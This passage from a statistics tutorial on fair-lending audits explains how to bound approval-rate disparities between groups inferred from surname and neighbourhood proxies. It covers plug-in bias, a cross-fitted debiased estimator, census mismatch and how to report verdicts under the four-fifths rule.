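The lower bound, max(0, p + q − 1), changes formula where p + q = 1, and the upper bound, min(p, q), changes formula where p = q. Near these points, random errors in the approval rate don't cancel out in the estimated bounds.

Suppose a lender has 100 applicants in each of 100 postcodes. Half the applicants in every postcode belong to group A, and the underlying approval rate is 50% everywhere, so any disparity between the groups from −100 to +100 points is possible. In a sample, the approval rates will scatter around 50% with a standard error of 5 points. Where the sample rate is 55%, at least 5% of applicants seem to be approved members of A, although the true minimum is zero. Where it is 45%, the estimated minimum is still zero, because a share can't be negative. The estimated minimum is therefore too high on average, and the estimated maximum is too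 low for the same reason.

In this example, the estimated range would be about −92 to +92 points. Each end has a standard error of only 0.6 points, so the usual interval would almost certainly miss part of the true set. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) calls this plug-in bias and describes the tradeoff behind it, in which more background variables tighten the bounds but make them harder to estimate. The problem is smaller for the fourth lender, because even with 100 files per neighbourhood its approval rates are more than two standard errors from any switching point.

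An auditor can merge small strata to reduce the bias, but *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) warns that this discards information and may widen the bounds. The auditor can also replace the sharp switch with a smooth curve, as *A sensitivity analysis for the average derivative effect* (2025) does for a related problem. *Debiased Machine Learning when Nuisance Parameters Appear in Indicator Functions* (Park, 2024) shows that more smoothing reduces the effect of estimation error but adds its own bias. For an audit, the curve should err towards a wider range.

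### The debiased estimator

With a few large strata, an auditor can use the observed rates directly. With thousands of surnames and addresses, the auditor needs models to predict approval and group membership from the proxies, and the models' errors carry over into the bounds. Kallus and colleagues give an estimator that removes most of this error:

1. Split the lender's file and the auxiliary file, which has groups and proxies, into several parts, say five.
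2. Using four parts of each file, train one model to predict approval and another to predict group membership.
3. Apply both models to the remaining part, and calculate the lower and upper limits for each record from its predictions.
4. Correct the limits for the average gap between what the models predicted and what the held-out records show.
5. Repeat until each part has been held out once, then average the results and convert them into bounds on the disparity.

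Holding out records in this way is called cross-fitting. A flexible model can memorise its training records, which would make its errors look smaller than they are.

The correction uses p̂(z) and q̂(z), the predicted chances that someone with proxies z is approved and belongs to group A, respectively. The lower limit on the chance of both is p̂(z) + q̂(z) − 1 where this sum is positive. Errors in both predictions matter there, so the estimator adds the average of (decision − p̂) from the lender's file and the average of (group − q̂) from the auxiliary file. Where the sum is negative, the lower limit is zero and needs no correction. The upper limit is the smaller of the two predictions, so only that prediction needs correcting.

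Suppose the model predicts an approval rate of 77% in the fourth lender's first neighbourhood, where the true rate is 80% and group A's share is 90%. The uncorrected lower limit is 0.77 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.67. Decisions in the held-out files exceed the predictions by 0.03 on average, and adding this difference corrects the limit to 0.70. After the correction, a prediction error still affects the limit mainly when it puts someone on the wrong side of a switching point.

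Kallus and colleagues then add 1.96 standard errors at each end, which covers the whole set at least 95% of the time in large samples. They also give a narrower interval meant to cover the set exactly 95% of the time, but its formula fails when the two ends move together. For the 200 files above, the formula would add no margin. They also calculate the standard errors as if each group's overall size were known exactly, although the auditor has to estimate it.

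The main conditions are these:

- Both groups are present.
- Few people have proxies that put them close to a switching point, and no stratum lies exactly on one.
- The models improve with more data, though they can do so slowly. In a typical case, 16 times as many records should at least halve their errors.
- The two files are independent random samples from the same population.

The estimator doesn't fix the problem in the postcode example, which violates the second condition. Kallus and colleagues note that no estimator has well-behaved sampling error in such a case.

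A census breaks the independence condition because it also includes the lender's applicants. Kallus and colleagues therefore treat the census shares as exact and count only the lender's sampling error. That is reasonable for the US surname list, which is a full count, but *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Imputed Demographic Disparity Estimates* (2024) points out that other inputs are samples, such as some name probabilities that come from a few states' voter records. The paper estimates the sampling error in the shares by area from replicate estimates designed for that purpose.

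An auditor who has only published totals may be unable to tell how the errors in those totals are related. *Partial Identification of Individual-Level Parameters Using Aggregate Data in a Nonparametric Model* (Moon, 2025) suggests computing a separate interval for each total and widening the intervals with a Bonferroni correction so that they hold jointly. Comparisons among three or more groups are harder still. Kallus and colleagues estimate the region of possible disparities but leave its confidence intervals to future research.

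### When the two files describe different people

No margin of error covers the possibility that a census gives the wrong group shares for a lender's applicants.

Suppose group A makes up 90% and 20% of residents in the fourth lender's two neighbourhoods, but 70% and 40% of its applicants.

| Source of the group shares | Neighbourhood 1 | Neighbourhood 2 | Bounds on the disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
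| Census residents | 90% | 20% | 19 to 80 points |
| Actual applicants | 70% | 40% | −21 to 80 points |

If the lender approved both groups at the same rate within each neighbourhood, the true disparity would be 15 points, below the range calculated from the census. The auditor would also have wrongly ruled out parity, because the correct range includes zero.

Auditors can check whether the variables shared by both files have the same distribution in each, but here that check would find nothing wrong. The only shared variable is neighbourhood, and both files could have half their people in each neighbourhood. Group A's overall share is also 55% in both populations. The check would find a difference if most applicants came from one neighbourhood, but weighting can correct for that. The debiased estimator would then need adjusting, because it averages over both files. Another shared variable,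 such as surname, can reveal more. If surnames common in group A are rarer among applicants than among residents of the same neighbourhood, the group shares probably differ too.

The CFPB's overcount of Black mortgage applicants suggests that such mismatches occur. *STRATA* (2025) cites research showing that BISG often misclassifies racial minorities in affluent neighbourhoods as White. This is weaker evidence, because assigning people to their most likely group would cause such errors even if the census shares were right for applicants.

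An auditor can instead calculate how large a mismatch would overturn the result. If each neighbourhood's census shares could be wrong by up to 5 points in either direction, the fourth lender's range would widen to between 9 and 90 points. Parity becomes possible once the error can reach 9.5 points. Readers who know the local loan market can then judge whether a mismatch of that size is likely.

### Reporting the result

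A report on such an audit can follow four steps:

1. State which variables were observed together for the same people. For the fourth lender, these are decision and neighbourhood in one file, and group and neighbourhood in another. No file has decision and group.
2. Give the bounds without assumptions about the missing joint distribution, with a confidence interval for the whole set. Explain why the two files should describe the same population and how large a mismatch would change the result.
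3. Give each narrower result beside the assumption that produces it.
4. Give a verdict based on the interval in step 2: parity ruled out, a disparity beyond the tolerance ruled out, or undecided.

The auditor should choose the tolerance before seeing the results. For the ratio of group B's approval rate to group A's, the four-fifths threshold allows anything from 0.8 to 1.25, because either group could have the lower rate. The table applies this range to four made-up audits and to the fourth lender, using all 2,000 of its files.

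| Audit | Bounds on the ratio | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 to 0.90 | 0.51 to 0.95 | Parity ruled out |
| 2 | 0.88 to 1.12 | 0.84 to 1.17 | Disparity beyond the tolerance ruled out |
| 3 | 0.70 to 1.10 | 0.66 to 1.15 | Undecided |
| 4 | 0.66 to 0.97 | 0.61 to 1.03 | Undecided |
| Fourth lender | 0.12 to 0.70 | 0.09 to 0.75 | Parity ruled out |

Ruling out parity doesn't settle whether a lender fails the four-fifths test. In audit 1 the ratio could be above or below 0.8. The fourth lender's whole interval is below 0.8, so it would fail however its approvals were divided, provided the census shares are right for its applicants. The first two verdicts can also both be true. For example, an interval from 0.85 to 0.95 would establish a disparity within the tolerance.

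Audits 3 and 4 are undecided for different reasons, which the report should explain. In audit 4, the bounds exclude parity but the sampling error doesn't, so more files of the same kind might settle the question. In audit 3 the bounds themselves include parity. The auditor needs better proxies, linked records or an assumption, and the report could show the effect of assumptions like this:

| Assumption about the missing joint distribution | Bounds on the ratio | 95% interval | Verdict under the assumption |
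|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 to 1.10 | 0.66 to 1.15 | Undecided |
| Between-group and within-group associations have the same sign | 0.74 to 0.93 | 0.70 to 0.97 | Parity ruled out |
| Conditional independence | 0.93 | 0.89 to 0.97 | Parity and a disparity beyond the tolerance both ruled out |

A false assumption can make the estimated lower bound exceed the upper bound, leaving an empty set. Moon treats an empty set as evidence against the assumption, and used exam results from Rhode Island school districts to reject the assumption that average results for each kind of student were the same in every district. A very short interval can also be a warning, because an assumption that only just fits the data can make a result look precise when the assumption is wrong (Stoye, 2020, *A Simple, Short, but Never-Empty Confidence Interval for Partially Identified Parameters*).

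When the errors of the two ends are unrelated, Stoye's remedy is to combine two intervals. The first widens the estimated bounds by 1.64 standard errors at each end, and the second extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of a weighted average of the two ends. If the estimated lower end were 35 points and the upper end 21, each with a standard error of 4, the first interval would be empty and the second would run from 22 to 34 points. This avoids false precision, but Stoye acknowledges that it may be unclear what the interval measures if the assumption is wrong.

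The lender in audit 3 could quote 0.93 from the last row as proof that it passes the four-fifths test, while a critic could quote 0.74 from the row above as proof that it fails. The auditor should therefore give "undecided" as the headline verdict, which is the result from the row that makes no assumption about how decisions and groups are related.
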